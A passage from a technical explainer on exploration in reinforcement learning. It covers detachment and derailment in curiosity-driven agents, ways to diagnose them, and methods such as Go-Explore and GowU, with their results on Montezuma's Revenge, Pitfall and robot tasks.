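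BeBold also gives no bonus along a familiar trail, so it can't lead an agent back to a frontier if the policy can no longer reach it. BeBold probably does better because the agent moves between corridors often enough to keep practising all the routes.

### Two locks

*PC-PG* (2020) describes an experiment closer to the two mazes. The agent's first action takes it into one of two "combination locks", each a chain of H steps. At every step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. The end of one lock gives a reward of 5 and the end of the other gives 2, but the agent can't tell which is which until it reaches the end. Each correct step also carries a penalty of 1/H, so an agent that considers only immediate rewards learns to go straight to a dead end.

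With locks of 5, 10 and 15 steps, PPO without a bonus never found the larger reward. PPO with RND found it in 40, 50 and 55 per cent of 20 runs. These rates are close to the 50 per cent we would expect if each agent picked one lock at random, finished it and never tried the other. A record of the states visited in one run shows that the agent reached the end of one lock, its policy soon became almost deterministic, and it did not go back to explore the other.

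The paper's own method, PC-PG, found the larger reward in every run. It stores earlier policies and uses them to reach the places where it trains new ones. The stored policies no longer change, so later training can't erase the routes they learned. The bonus rewards each new policy for going where the stored ones rarely go.

This supports the idea that agents need a lasting memory of the routes they have found. But finishing either lock gives a positive total reward, even after subtracting the step penalties. An RND agent that keeps returning to the lock worth 2 may be pursuing the task's reward, and the bonuses in the other lock may not have run out. The experiment shows an agent failing to go back to the other lock, but does not establish that it failed because the bonuses there had run out.

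PC-PG also explored much more than PPO with RND in mazes with no task reward, so the pull of a known reward can't explain that difference. However, the comparison measured only how much of the maze each agent covered.

### Stuck at a frontier it can still reach

An agent can stop making progress without having lost track of its frontier. Fedus and colleagues trained an agent with a pseudo-count bonus on Montezuma's Revenge until its score levelled off at 6,600. They made a copy that began every episode at the point where the original had got stuck. The copy trained only on what came after that point, and its training could not affect the original. It reliably got further and scored up to 14,500. A new agent with random starting weights also got past that point, but neither longer training nor a larger network helped the original.

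Fedus and colleagues conclude that the problem was interference, because the agent couldn't learn from experience beyond the frontier without damaging the value estimates that had got it there. They divided the beginning of the game into five stages by score and found that training on any one of them increased the prediction errors in all the others. This failure resembles detachment in that a learner placed at the frontier could continue exploring, but it differs because the original agent could still reach the frontier, and its replay buffer even contained experience from beyond it.

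This is good evidence that agents forget in the way detachment requires, but it also shows that forgetting can stop an agent while its frontier is still within reach. The problem does not depend on curiosity. When Fedus and colleagues repeated the experiment across the Atari games using an agent without a bonus, the copies improved on the originals in 75 per cent of games, with a median gain of 25 per cent.

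Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a simulated robot arm that failed to learn to grasp an object when trained with a count bonus. Their analysis of its visit counts suggested that the cause was derailment rather than detachment.

### Checking an agent for detachment

To test for detachment directly, a designer needs records from earlier in training. When the agent finds a new area, the designer can save the simulator's state at the frontier, the route that led there and a copy of the policy. If exploration later stalls, the designer can use these records to check the frontier, the trail and the agent's memory separately.

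The first step is to place the agent at the old frontier, let it take random actions for a while and measure the unnormalised bonus with the current predictor. If the bonus is much higher than in the starting room, the area is still worth exploring by the agent's own measure. If it is just as low, the agent may have explored the area since, or the predictor may have generalised from a similar-looking place, such as the east maze. If the predictor has generalised, remembering the route would not be enough to bring the agent back.

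The designer should also measure the bonuses along the saved route. If they are still high, the agent should be able to relearn the route.

To check whether the agent has forgotten how to reach the frontier, the designer can run the current policy and the saved copy from the starting point without exploratory noise. If the saved policy reaches the frontier on 60 per cent of tries and the current one fails 300 times in a row, the current success rate is very probably below 1 per cent. If the saved policy rarely reaches it either, the agent probably found the frontier by luck and never learned the route.

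A policy may also still be able to follow most of the route but no longer start it. Placing the agent a few moves along the route helps distinguish this from complete forgetting. If the agent continues to the frontier from there, its value estimate for the first few moves is worth checking.

Detachment is likely if the bonus at the frontier is high, the bonuses along the trail are spent, and the agent has forgotten the route. To confirm it, the designer can make two copies of the agent, then restore the bonuses along the trail for one and retrain the other on the saved route until it can follow the route again and its value estimates reflect the bonus at the end. If detachment is the cause, either change should be enough to get the agent back to the frontier. If both copies reach the frontier but get no further, the problem lies beyond it, as it did for the agent that Fedus and colleagues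 studied.

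## Derailment: how an agent fails to get back to a known place

Ecoffet and colleagues define derailment as an agent's exploratory mechanisms preventing it from returning to states it has already visited. The agent can remember the way to a frontier and still expect a bonus there, but rarely arrive because its own random actions knock it off course. This differs from detachment, in which the agent has lost track of the frontier.

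### Two layers of exploration

A curiosity bonus rewards a new state only after the agent has reached it, so the agent usually relies on randomness to get there the first time. This randomness typically comes from epsilon-greedy exploration or from sampling each action from the policy's probabilities. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes adding a small random amount to each action as still common practice in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as motor forces.

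Ecoffet and colleagues describe two layers of exploration. Random disturbance leads the agent to states with a high bonus, and the bonus then rewards it for returning to them. But the disturbance normally continues during the return, so it can also prevent the agent from reaching those states again.

### The arithmetic of a return trip

Suppose the way back takes n precise steps, noise disturbs each step with probability p, and a single disturbance ruins the attempt. The agent then arrives with probability

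(1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of disturbance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 1 in 140 billion |

For an agent to have an even chance of arriving, the probability p of a wrong action at each step must fall in inverse proportion to the distance, from about 0.7 per cent for 100 steps to 0.14 per cent for 500. With epsilon-greedy exploration, p is a little lower than ε because the random action is sometimes the right one. If there are four actions and ε is 1 per cent, p is 0.75 per cent, and the agent completes 100 steps on 47 per cent of tries.

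Derailment also lowers the estimated value of heading to the frontier. With p at 1 per cent, a bonus of 1 that is 500 steps away adds less than 0.007 to the expected return, even without discounting. A bonus of 0.05 close to the start is worth more, so training may steer the agent away from the frontier. Once the agent stops practising the route, it may forget the way, so derailment can cause detachment.

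### When the agent can recover

The formula assumes that every disturbance is fatal, which is rarely true of a whole route. If only one disturbance in ten is fatal, the chance of completing 500 steps with p at 1 per cent rises from 0.7 to 61 per cent. If none is fatal and each adds ten steps, the trip takes about 555 steps, and the agent fails only if it runs out of time.

Montezuma's Revenge must be fairly forgiving in this sense. Burda and colleagues' RND agents regularly got through many rooms even though the game repeated their previous action a quarter of the time. If every repeat had been fatal, they would have completed 100 steps about once in three trillion tries. The repeated action was probably often the one the agent had chosen anyway, or a mistake it could correct. The n in the formula should therefore count only the steps where an error can't be undone, such as a jump over a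 pit.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some evidence from simulated robots learning to walk and run. Slight noise in the robots' observations seriously hurt performance on the harder tasks, while noise in their actions caused a noticeable drop only when it was strong. The paper notes that the two kinds of noise are not directly comparable, because the simulated physics absorbs some of the action noise. These tasks also reward steady movement rather than reaching a distant place, so they are only a rough guide to derailment.

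An agent has to learn to recover, which requires experience of being off course. Some noise on the way back can therefore be useful, as long as it causes only small errors.

### Less noise, and its price

The simplest remedy is to use less noise throughout training, but Ecoffet and colleagues object that the agent then hardly explores once it reaches the frontier. For example, suppose an agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with four actions, and the frontier is 100 precise steps away. The next discovery takes three particular actions in a row, none of which the policy would choose by itself.

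| Chance of a random action | Reaches the frontier | Makes the discovery, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 47% | 1 in 140 million |
| 4% throughout | 5% | 1 in 21 million |
| 10% throughout | 0.04% | 1 in 160 million |
| None on the way, 100% at the frontier | 100% | 1 in 64 |

The best constant setting here is about 4 per cent, but this is still hundreds of thousands of times worse than separating the return from the exploration.

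Another common remedy is to anneal the noise, lowering it as training goes on. Early on, the agent explores a lot but keeps derailing. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that by the time the noise is low enough for the agent to reach a distant state reliably, too little noise remains for it to explore from there. In the example, annealing moves the agent up the table from 10 per cent noise to 1 per cent, and its chance in a single episode never exceeds 1 in 21 million.

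A policy that samples its actions from learned probabilities could avoid this trade-off if it strongly favoured one action on familiar ground and spread its probability over many actions in new places. But neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike any they have trained on, so the policy may also strongly favour one action in a room it has never seen. Designers usually respond with an entropy bonus, a training term that encourages the policy to spread its probability over more actions. Because this term applies equally along the whole route, reducing it to prevent derailment also reduces exploration once the agent arrives.

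Noise can also start late in the episode, after the agent has had time to travel. *When should agents explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) tested agents that switched between exploring and pursuing the score within an episode. Over seven Atari games, this did better than taking random actions 1 per cent of the time. Starting each episode by pursuing the score reliably helped in some games and hurt in others, perhaps because early choices can determine what is possible later. Agents that started this way and could adjust the timing often delayed exploration for a long time, in some cases up to 10,000 steps.

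Grouping random actions together helps even if the group's timing is random. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a 1 per cent chance of a random action at each step, the first 500 steps are undisturbed only 0.7 per cent of the time. If ten random actions instead come in a single block, placed anywhere in the episode, the first 500 steps are undisturbed about half the time. In Frostbite, a game in which random actions easily kill the player, switching between exploiting and exploring at random times did better than switching after a fixed number of steps. Pîslar and colleagues suggest this may be because some episodes happened to have very little noise.

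The designer has to choose when late noise starts, and no single starting time suits frontiers at different distances. If noise of 1 per cent starts at step 300 and the frontier is 500 steps away, the agent has to get through 200 noisy steps and succeeds 13 per cent of the time. If the frontier is only 100 steps away, the agent reaches it and then follows its policy without noise for another 200 steps. The agents that Pîslar and colleagues tested also travelled by pursuing the game score, which leads to a frontier only if there are points on the way.

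Ecoffet and colleagues propose keeping the noise low in areas the agent knows well and high in unknown ones. An earlier method from *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) did part of this for safety. In a car-parking task, its agent repeated stored actions without added noise whenever it recognised the state. But such an agent no longer tests alternatives in familiar places, and it needs a reliable way to tell which places are familiar.

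Many designers train a policy with noise and remove the noise only when they deploy it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) analyse this practice in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* and find a similar trade-off. With less noise, the policy being trained is closer to the one that will be deployed, but learning can become much slower or get stuck on a poor solution. Removing the noise at the end may give a reliable policy, but it doesn't help the agent explore during training.

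### The robot that could not learn to grasp

The main experimental evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that Ecoffet and colleagues trained with a count bonus. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO without a curiosity bonus found no reward in a billion frames.

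Ecoffet and colleagues then added a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the number of episodes in which the agent had entered a cell. They used the same cells as for Go-Explore, their method of storing states and returning to them. Each cell recorded the position of the gripper to within half a metre, whether one or both fingers were touching the object, and whether the object was on the target shelf. For the shelves with doors, it also included the positions of the door and latch. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 24 seconds, ample time to complete the task.

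After a billion frames, the agents with the bonus had found only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore found with a fiftieth of the data. They never found a reward, even after 2 billion frames. They received bonuses for touching the object but did not learn to grasp it reliably, so they could not reach a large fraction of the cells, including those needed to earn the reward.

To find out why, Ecoffet and colleagues compared visit counts in 20 runs for three stages: touching the object with one finger, grasping it with both, and lifting it. Every run discovered touching and grasping. In 18 of them, the count for grasping was at most a tenth of the count for touching. In the remaining two, those counts were closer, but one run never discovered lifting, and the other had a lifting count less than a tenth of its grasping count.

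The grasping cells often had some of the lowest counts of all the cells discovered, and so some of the highest bonuses. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the agents had a reason to return to grasping but that exploratory noise kept them from doing so. Detachment does not explain this failure well, because the bonus for grasping had not run out. The agents also kept touching the object, so they had not lost track of the area.

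But the agents may also have had too little incentive to grasp. With a bonus of 1/√n, a count ten times smaller makes the bonus only about three times larger. If an agent has touched the object in a million episodes and grasped it in 100,000, touching earns a bonus of 0.001 and grasping about 0.003. Unless training rescales the bonus, ordinary variation between episodes could easily hide a difference this small.

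The agents may also have been bad at learning from their rare successes. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compared the best experience agents generated during training with what their policies went on to achieve. The best experience was typically two to three times better. Adding RND raised scores but widened this gap, so the agents found better behaviour without learning to repeat most of it. An agent that grasps an object once by luck may likewise fail to learn from it and be unable to do it again, even without noise.

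McClinton, Levy and Konidaris (2021), in *HAC Explore*, note that exploration bonuses had mostly succeeded in tasks with a short list of actions, not in long tasks with continuous actions. Their method divides a long task into short subtasks, each with its own target state. It solved a simulated robot task that takes more than 1,000 actions, even though it added noise to most of its actions during training. This suggests that an agent can succeed despite noise if it can correct its course along the way. However, moving across a field tolerates more error than grasping an object with two fingers.

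Whitney and colleagues describe slow learning from too little data as a weakness of curiosity bonuses, but this is a less likely explanation after a billion frames. The comparison with Go-Explore can't show which explanation is right, because on this task Go-Explore returned to a state by reloading it in the simulator, which removes both the noise and any need to learn or remember how to grasp.

The visit counts are good evidence that the agents discovered grasping and rarely repeated it, but they don't show that noise was the cause. Ecoffet and colleagues' network for the robot also outputs how random each action should be, so training could in principle have reduced the noise where grasping required precision. The most direct check would have been to run the trained policies with the noise off, but they do not report doing this.

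### Telling derailment from detachment

To test for derailment, a designer can pick a state the agent has reached before, run the current policy many times with its usual noise and many times without, and count how often the agent reaches the state in each case. Without noise, the agent takes the action with the highest probability or estimated value, or the average action if actions are continuous.

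| Arrives with noise | Arrives without noise | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Often | Derailment |
| Rarely | Rarely | Detachment, or the agent never learned the route |
| Often | Often | An obstacle beyond the known state |
| Often | Rarely | The policy depends on randomness |

The two arrival rates also give an estimate of how often a disturbance makes the agent fail. Suppose the route takes 200 steps, noise disturbs 1 per cent of them, and the agent arrives on 80 per cent of tries without noise and 30 per cent with it. If every disturbance caused failure, the agent would arrive on about 11 per cent of noisy tries. A rate of 30 per cent means that roughly half of the disturbances cause failure.

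In a fully deterministic game, a policy without noise does the same thing every time, so a hundred runs provide no more information than one. The designer can vary the start slightly, for example by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, as is common in Atari tests.

Berseth's experiments include a version of this test, with mixed results. In simplified versions of Breakout and Space Invaders, DQN agents did well once their random actions were switched off. In Breakout they came close to the average of the best 5 per cent of their experience. Their policies had learned good behaviour, but noise from the random actions had been disrupting it. PPO agents, however, did poorly without noise in Montezuma's Revenge and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Berseth suggests that in HalfCheetah the agent quickly reached situations unlike those it had trained on.

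An agent that fails without noise may still remember the route. For example, its policy may have learned to pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so its average action leads straight into the obstacle. Testing several noise levels helps to detect this, since such an agent should do better with a little noise than with none. If an agent fails at every level, the designer can check for forgetting with a saved copy of the policy, as in the test for detachment.

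The designer can confirm derailment without retraining the agent by keeping exploration noise off until the agent reaches the frontier and then turning it up. A derailed agent should start finding new states almost at once, while a detached agent first has to relearn the way there.

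## Go-Explore: store states, return to them, then explore

Go-Explore is a family of algorithms that Ecoffet and colleagues designed to prevent both detachment and derailment. It keeps a record of the states it has visited, so it can't lose track of a frontier. It also returns to a recorded state before it starts acting at random, so random actions can't throw it off on the way there.

### The algorithm in five steps

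Go-Explore keeps its record in an archive, which at first contains only the starting state. It repeats the first four steps below until time runs out, then carries out the fifth.

1. Choose a cell from the archive. A cell is a group of similar states that counts as one entry.
2. Return to the state stored for that cell, without exploratory noise.
3. Explore from there by taking random actions.
4. Update the archive by adding every new cell and replacing a stored route when a better one turns up.
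5. Train a policy on the best routes, so that it can succeed even when the game is unpredictable.

For each cell, the archive stores the actions that led there from the start, a copy of the simulator's state, the score so far and the length of the route. A new route is better if it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps. Finding better routes to known cells can keep raising the score after Go-Explore stops finding new cells. In Pitfall, with cells based on the player's position, it found no new cells after about 2 billion frames, but its best score rose for about another billion.

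When Go-Explore finds a better route to a cell, it does not change the stored routes to cells beyond it. Two states in the same cell can differ in small ways, such as an enemy's position, so the old actions might fail if they followed the new route.

The first four steps use no neural network, so there is no training to be forgotten during exploration. The exception is a later version that uses a policy to return to stored states.

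### What counts as one cell

If the cells are too fine, the archive fills up with near-duplicates. If they are too coarse, important states fall into cells that already exist, so Go-Explore never stores them.

The simplest cells are shrunken screen images. Go-Explore converts each image to grayscale, reduces it to 11 × 8 pixels and keeps only eight levels of brightness. An Atari image of 160 × 210 pixels becomes 88 numbers, and two images belong to the same cell if all 88 match. Ecoffet and colleagues found these settings by trying many combinations.

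Their later paper, "First return, then explore", automates the choice. At intervals, Go-Explore tries different image sizes and brightness levels on a sample of recent frames and rates each setting by

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells that the sample falls into, T is the target number of cells, and H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. A perfectly even spread scores 1 if it covers the target number of cells and 0.5 if it covers four times as many.

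The other kind of cell uses knowledge of the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, it consists of the player's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, the keys the player holds, and the rooms where those keys were found. In Pitfall, it consists of only the position and the room. Short hand-written programs extract this information from the screen. In both games, for instance, they locate the player by finding pixels with a particular amount of red. The final policy takes only the screen as input, whichever kind of cell Go-Explore used to explore.

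### Visit counts as a lottery

Go-Explore chooses cells at random, with higher chances for those it has visited less. In the later version for Atari, Ecoffet and colleagues give each cell the weight

W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration rounds that have visited the cell. The chance of choosing a cell is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive.

The 2019 version weights each cell by a sum of terms based on three counts: how often Go-Explore has visited the cell, how often it has chosen the cell, and how often it has chosen the cell since doing so last led to something new. Each term includes a constant of 0.00001, so no cell's chance of being chosen falls to zero. With position-based cells, a cell also gets extra weight if a neighbouring position is missing from the archive.

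Suppose the archive contains 10,000 familiar cells with C = 9,999 and one frontier cell with C = 3. The familiar cells have a weight of 0.01 each, or 100 in total, and the frontier cell has a weight of 0.5, so each draw has about a 0.5 per cent chance of selecting it. Go-Explore draws cells in batches of 100, which gives it a 39 per cent chance of returning to the frontier at least once per batch. The frontier cell keeps its weight of 0.5 however long Go-Explore spends elsewhere.

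The formula for W is almost the same as for a count bonus, but here the counts only guide sampling, and no policy has to learn to maximise a bonus. A value estimate can take many visits to adjust to a shrinking bonus, whereas Go-Explore uses the latest counts the next time it samples a state. It can also return to the frontier through familiar states, because it doesn't need rewards along the way.

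### The return and the 100 random actions

The easiest way to return is to load the saved state of the simulator. A frontier 500 precise steps from the start is then as easy to reach as one right next to the start. If the game is deterministic, Go-Explore can also replay the stored actions, but loading the state instead cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

Go-Explore then takes 100 random actions, or fewer if the episode ends. At each step it repeats its previous action with 95 per cent probability, so it holds an action for about 20 steps on average. This carries the player across a room, whereas choosing a new action at every step would mostly produce jitter. On the robot task, Go-Explore takes 30 random actions and repeats the previous one 90 per cent of the time.

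### Turning a route into a policy

A stored route is a fixed list of actions that fails as soon as the game behaves differently, so Go-Explore ends with a step that Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification. They use the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen introduced in 2018. It places the agent near the end of the route and trains it with PPO until it scores at least as well from there as the route did. It then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats until the agent can play from the beginning.

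At each stage, the agent already knows how to play most of what comes next, so it doesn't have to search for a distant reward. It trains only on the game score, so its reward doesn't fade. It doesn't have to copy the route, so it can drop detours and find improvements.

Robustification succeeded in only 40 per cent of attempts when the agent learned from one route through the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, but in all five attempts when it learned from ten routes found in separate runs. It also took 4.35 billion frames, while the exploration runs that completed the first level needed 640 million on average.

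### Scores and their conditions

The table gives average scores after robustification. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the policies with two kinds of randomness. Each game began with a random number of steps of doing nothing, up to 30, and then repeated the previous action a quarter of the time (sticky actions). Exploration took place in a deterministic game.

| Version | Cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
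|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Shrunken images | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019 | Position and keys | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021 | Shrunken images, tuned automatically | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021 | Position and keys | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

The earlier best score in Montezuma's Revenge was 11,618, so Go-Explore nearly quadrupled it without any knowledge of the game. Position-based cells led to much higher scores, but the difference in exploration is smaller than those scores suggest. The levels after the third are almost identical to it. In the 2019 experiment, the policies learned from routes that ended with level 3 and went on to complete about 50 levels on average, so much of the 666,474 comes from repeating what they had learned. A better measure of exploration is the time to complete the first level, which fell from 640 million frames with image cells to 58 million with position-based ones.

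Go-Explore also found a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room at the end of a level and keep collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. Of the 57 runs with image cells that completed the first level, 51 used the bug in their best route. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before robustification.

In Pitfall, the 2021 score with image cells is only slightly above the human average of 6,463. Ecoffet and colleagues give the earlier best as zero because they count only results with sticky actions. Without sticky actions, which is easier, Never Give Up had averaged 8,400 and its successor, Agent57, had scored 18,756. But Go-Explore scored higher than Agent57 in 7 of the 11 games that Ecoffet and colleagues compared. Go-Explore used 30 billion frames for most of these games, and Agent57 used 100 billion.

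On the simulated robot task, where the count bonus had failed, Go-Explore needed only 20 million frames of exploration to find ways of placing the object on each of the four shelves, some of which involved throwing it. The reported success rate of 99 per cent means that 198 of 200 robustification runs produced a policy that kept its own success rate above 98.5 per cent for a set period of training.

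### Returning with a learned policy

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that never loads a saved state. It trains a goal-conditioned policy, whose input includes the cell it should reach next. The agent still chooses a destination from the archive, but it has to get there by playing the game, with sticky actions switched on.

Policies of this kind tend to fail when the goal is far away, so the agent follows the stored route one cell at a time. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell, or any of the nine after it, and a reward of 3 at the destination. Unlike a curiosity bonus, these rewards don't shrink with repetition. The policy also trains on the game score and on stored routes.

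To limit derailment, the agent adds extra randomness only when it is stuck. Its action probabilities depend on a number e, which is normally 1. If the agent takes longer to reach the next cell than the stored route did, e rises to

e = 1 + (0.01 × steps overdue)²

After 100 overdue steps e is 2, and after 200 it is 5. A higher e makes the action probabilities more even. If the policy normally prefers one action to another by 9 to 1, the ratio falls to 3 to 1 when e is 2 and about 1.6 to 1 when e is 5. An agent that is on schedule gets no extra noise.

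After returning to a stored state, the agent explores half the time with random actions and half the time by giving its policy new goals, such as a neighbouring cell that is not in the archive. Early in training the two methods did equally well, but by the end the agent had found about four times as many new cells with the policy as with random actions. The policy could reuse a skill such as getting past an obstacle, while an agent taking random actions has to rediscover it each time.

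Using position-based cells, this version scored 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 in Pitfall after 10 billion. The version that loads saved states, also with position-based cells, scored about 18 times as much in Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much in Pitfall, although the two versions also differed in other settings.

### Objections and replies

The first announcement of Go-Explore set off a debate about whether loading saved states is fair. A physical robot can't jump back to an earlier state, and most of the methods that Go-Explore outscored had to play every episode from the start. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most training already takes place in simulators, where saving a state is easy, and that researchers should use it if it solves problems nothing else can. They propose separate benchmarks for tasks that allow it and tasks that don't. The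 version with a learned return policy is a stronger answer, because it shows that the approach can work without saved states. But they tested it only with hand-made cells, so it doesn't show that Go-Explore can work without saved states and hand-made cells at the same time.

Deterministic training can also produce solutions that cannot be made robust. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe bridge some distance away. In a deterministic simulator, Go-Explore can find a lucky sequence of steps between the cars, saving its progress after each one. This route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the safe route in the archive. Robustification then fails, because no policy can cross between the cars reliably when the traffic changes.

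One proposed remedy is to give robustification more routes to learn from, including some that use the bridge. A learned return policy also helps, because it would have to cross the road again on every trip and would rarely succeed. The problem did not stop robustification in the 2021 experiments, but those tasks may have contained few such traps.

The objection to hand-made cells has the most experimental support. With the 2019 image cells, Go-Explore explored 22 rooms of Pitfall and found no reward, while with position-based cells it explored all 255. Many of the rooms look almost the same but require different actions, and the image cells merge them. With 16 levels of brightness instead of 8, Go-Explore explored up to 30 rooms, but then ran out of memory. Automatic tuning and longer runs later raised the score to the human average. Ecoffet and colleagues expect that more complex environments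 will need learned cells and more intelligent exploration than random actions.

### Do the scores confirm the diagnosis?

Ecoffet and colleagues present the scores as support for their view that detachment and derailment limit curious agents. But Go-Explore differs from an agent with a curiosity bonus in many ways, any of which could raise the score. It keeps an archive, returns to saved states without noise, skips the frames needed to return, explores in a deterministic game, repeats its random actions for longer, prefers routes with high scores, and learns its final policy from examples.

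On the robot task, Go-Explore and the count bonus used the same cells, so the choice of cells can't explain why the count bonus failed, but Go-Explore's saved states might. The version with a learned return policy shows that high scores don't depend on saved states or a deterministic game. Testing the diagnosis would require comparing Go-Explore with a curious agent that has the same position-based cells and the same stored routes to practise on.

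A more direct experiment would change one part of Go-Explore at a time. To measure derailment, researchers could add noise to the return. To measure detachment, they could delete cells that Go-Explore has not chosen recently. The existing scores are good evidence for Go-Explore as a whole, but they don't show how much each problem contributed.

### A search that discards most of its frontiers

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduces a newer method similar to the second experiment. Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU) also loads saved states but keeps no permanent archive. It runs several groups of game copies in parallel. In each copy, the agent mostly repeats one random action for a short burst of steps. GowU then selects the surviving copy with the highest score in each group. If scores are tied, it selects the copy whose screen gives the largest RND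 prediction error, meaning the one that looks newest.

Copies that have died restart from the winner's state. After several bursts, the rest of the group does too, and GowU deletes states that no current copy descends from. If every copy in a group dies at once, each returns to an earlier state on its own path and tries again.

Like Go-Explore, GowU uses novelty only to guide the search. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training a policy to seek novelty wastes experience because the reward keeps changing. An RND agent trained normally averages 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge. With the same kind of novelty signal, GowU found routes that scored 98,249 on average after 400 million frames, and policies trained on those routes with the backward algorithm averaged 196,312. RND's error could therefore guide a search much further than RND agents get. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain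 came from saving states or from not training a policy to seek novelty, since GowU changes both.

GowU's results also cast some doubt on the importance of detachment in these games. Each time a group restarts from its winner, it gives up its other frontiers, which is what Go-Explore's archive is meant to prevent. Yet GowU found better routes than Go-Explore with far less data, and it performed worse when Mhammedi and Cohan switched off the group restarts. It failed altogether when they stopped using novelty to choose the winner. In Montezuma's Revenge, at least, reliably following one promising frontier seems to matter more than remembering all of them. The archive might work better in a game with many long dead ends.

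GowU needs no cells, but it uses some knowledge of each task. During the search, losing a life counts as death, and so does losing points in Pitfall. Mhammedi and Cohan also switched off Pitfall's timer for the search and turned it back on for training and testing. The search ran with sticky actions, but it saves its progress, so it can still keep a lucky result that no policy could repeat, as in the highway example.

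Mhammedi and Cohan also tested GowU on simulated tasks with a robot hand, where the final policies worked from camera images. The policies succeeded 100 per cent of the time at driving in a nail with a hammer, 98 per cent at opening a door and 95 per cent at moving a ball to a target. They turned off the tasks' usual rewards for partial progress and left only a reward for completion, but during the search GowU received an extra reward for first touching the right object, and a copy that lost contact counted as dead. This gave the search useful guidance on grasping, the step where the robot with the count bonus got stuck.

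### Looking for holes in the map

Other work keeps the archive and improves how cells are chosen. As the archive grows, random selection is spread over more cells, so each frontier is chosen less often. In the earlier example, having 20,000 familiar cells instead of 10,000 would halve the frontier's chance of being chosen.

*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds one term to Go-Explore's weights. The program looks for holes in the map, which are unvisited regions surrounded by visited cells, and gives extra weight to the cells around each hole, with more for larger holes. The extra weight grows with the archive, so it doesn't get diluted. Each time the program chooses a cell to try to enter the hole, that cell's share of the extra weight falls. If every cell around the hole uses up its attempts, the program treats the region as solid and stops trying to enter it.

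Carlson compared the two methods on 189 two-dimensional worlds with chambers, mazes and bottlenecks, allowing a million steps in each. TopoExplore found the goal in 167 worlds and Go-Explore in 152. In worlds where both succeeded, the median was 126,000 steps for TopoExplore and 186,000 for Go-Explore. PPO with RND found the goal in only 4 worlds. Carlson built the benchmark to vary the shape of the worlds, so the results show what the extra term can do where holes are common.

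Holes are rare in Montezuma's Revenge. Even when TopoExplore looked for them on a map of whole rooms, only 7 of 100 runs surrounded a room before entering it, and its scores were about the same as Go-Explore's. A variant that also looked for doors and keys did better, with a median score of 36,000 against 31,400, but Carlson did not give Go-Explore the same information, so the gain may have nothing to do with holes.

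Another version of Go-Explore works in simulated homes without loading saved states. It travels to each place it selects and maps its surroundings with a depth camera. Carlson used these trips to train a separate navigation model to find objects. The model succeeded 18 per cent of the time in homes it had not seen, compared with 11 per cent when trained on shortest paths to the same kinds of objects. A shortest path leads straight to an object the robot can't yet see, so it contains no examples of searching.

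### Learned cells and learned skills

Mhammedi and Cohan say that Latent Go-Explore needs neither hand-made cells nor a deterministic game, but has other limitations. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the world could replace the simulator. An agent could then return to a state inside the model, but only as reliably as the model predicts the game.

When an agent must travel back to a state by itself, it matters a lot how exactly it has to match the goal. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue that a skill for reaching one complete state is useful only in a small part of the environment, so the agent needs far too many skills. Their algorithm picks a few relevant features for each goal and ignores the rest. Position-based cells, which are designed by hand, similarly ignore details such as where the enemies are.

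Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, have an agent learn its own skills for travelling long distances. The agent, Wayfarer, first learns features u of the screen that change slowly as it plays, which often reflect large-scale movement such as going from one area to another. For each feature it learns one skill that raises the value and another that lowers it. The reward for raising it over a stretch of play is

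u(later screen) − u(earlier screen)

These rewards don't fade with repetition, but they do change, because the features are still being learned. A skill that once led to a key may later lead somewhere else. Wayfarer therefore stores most of a skill's individual actions in a replay buffer, so that its main policy can learn the route and keep it even if the skill changes. In a run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent used skills heavily in rooms it had just discovered and relied more on single actions as the rooms became familiar.

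In Private Eye, a detective game, one skill learned to reach a gun within the first 6 per cent of training, although finding the gun takes about 600 correct decisions.

### Where the hard games stand now

GowU currently leads by a wide margin among methods that don't use hand-made cells or other game-specific features to represent states. The table shows average scores with sticky actions at test time. Mhammedi and Cohan read the figures for BYOL-Hindsight, a method by Jarrett and colleagues, off a graph. MEME is a successor to Agent57.

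| Method | Loads saved states | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | No | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | No | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,330 |
| Go-Explore (2021) | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| GowU | Yes | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

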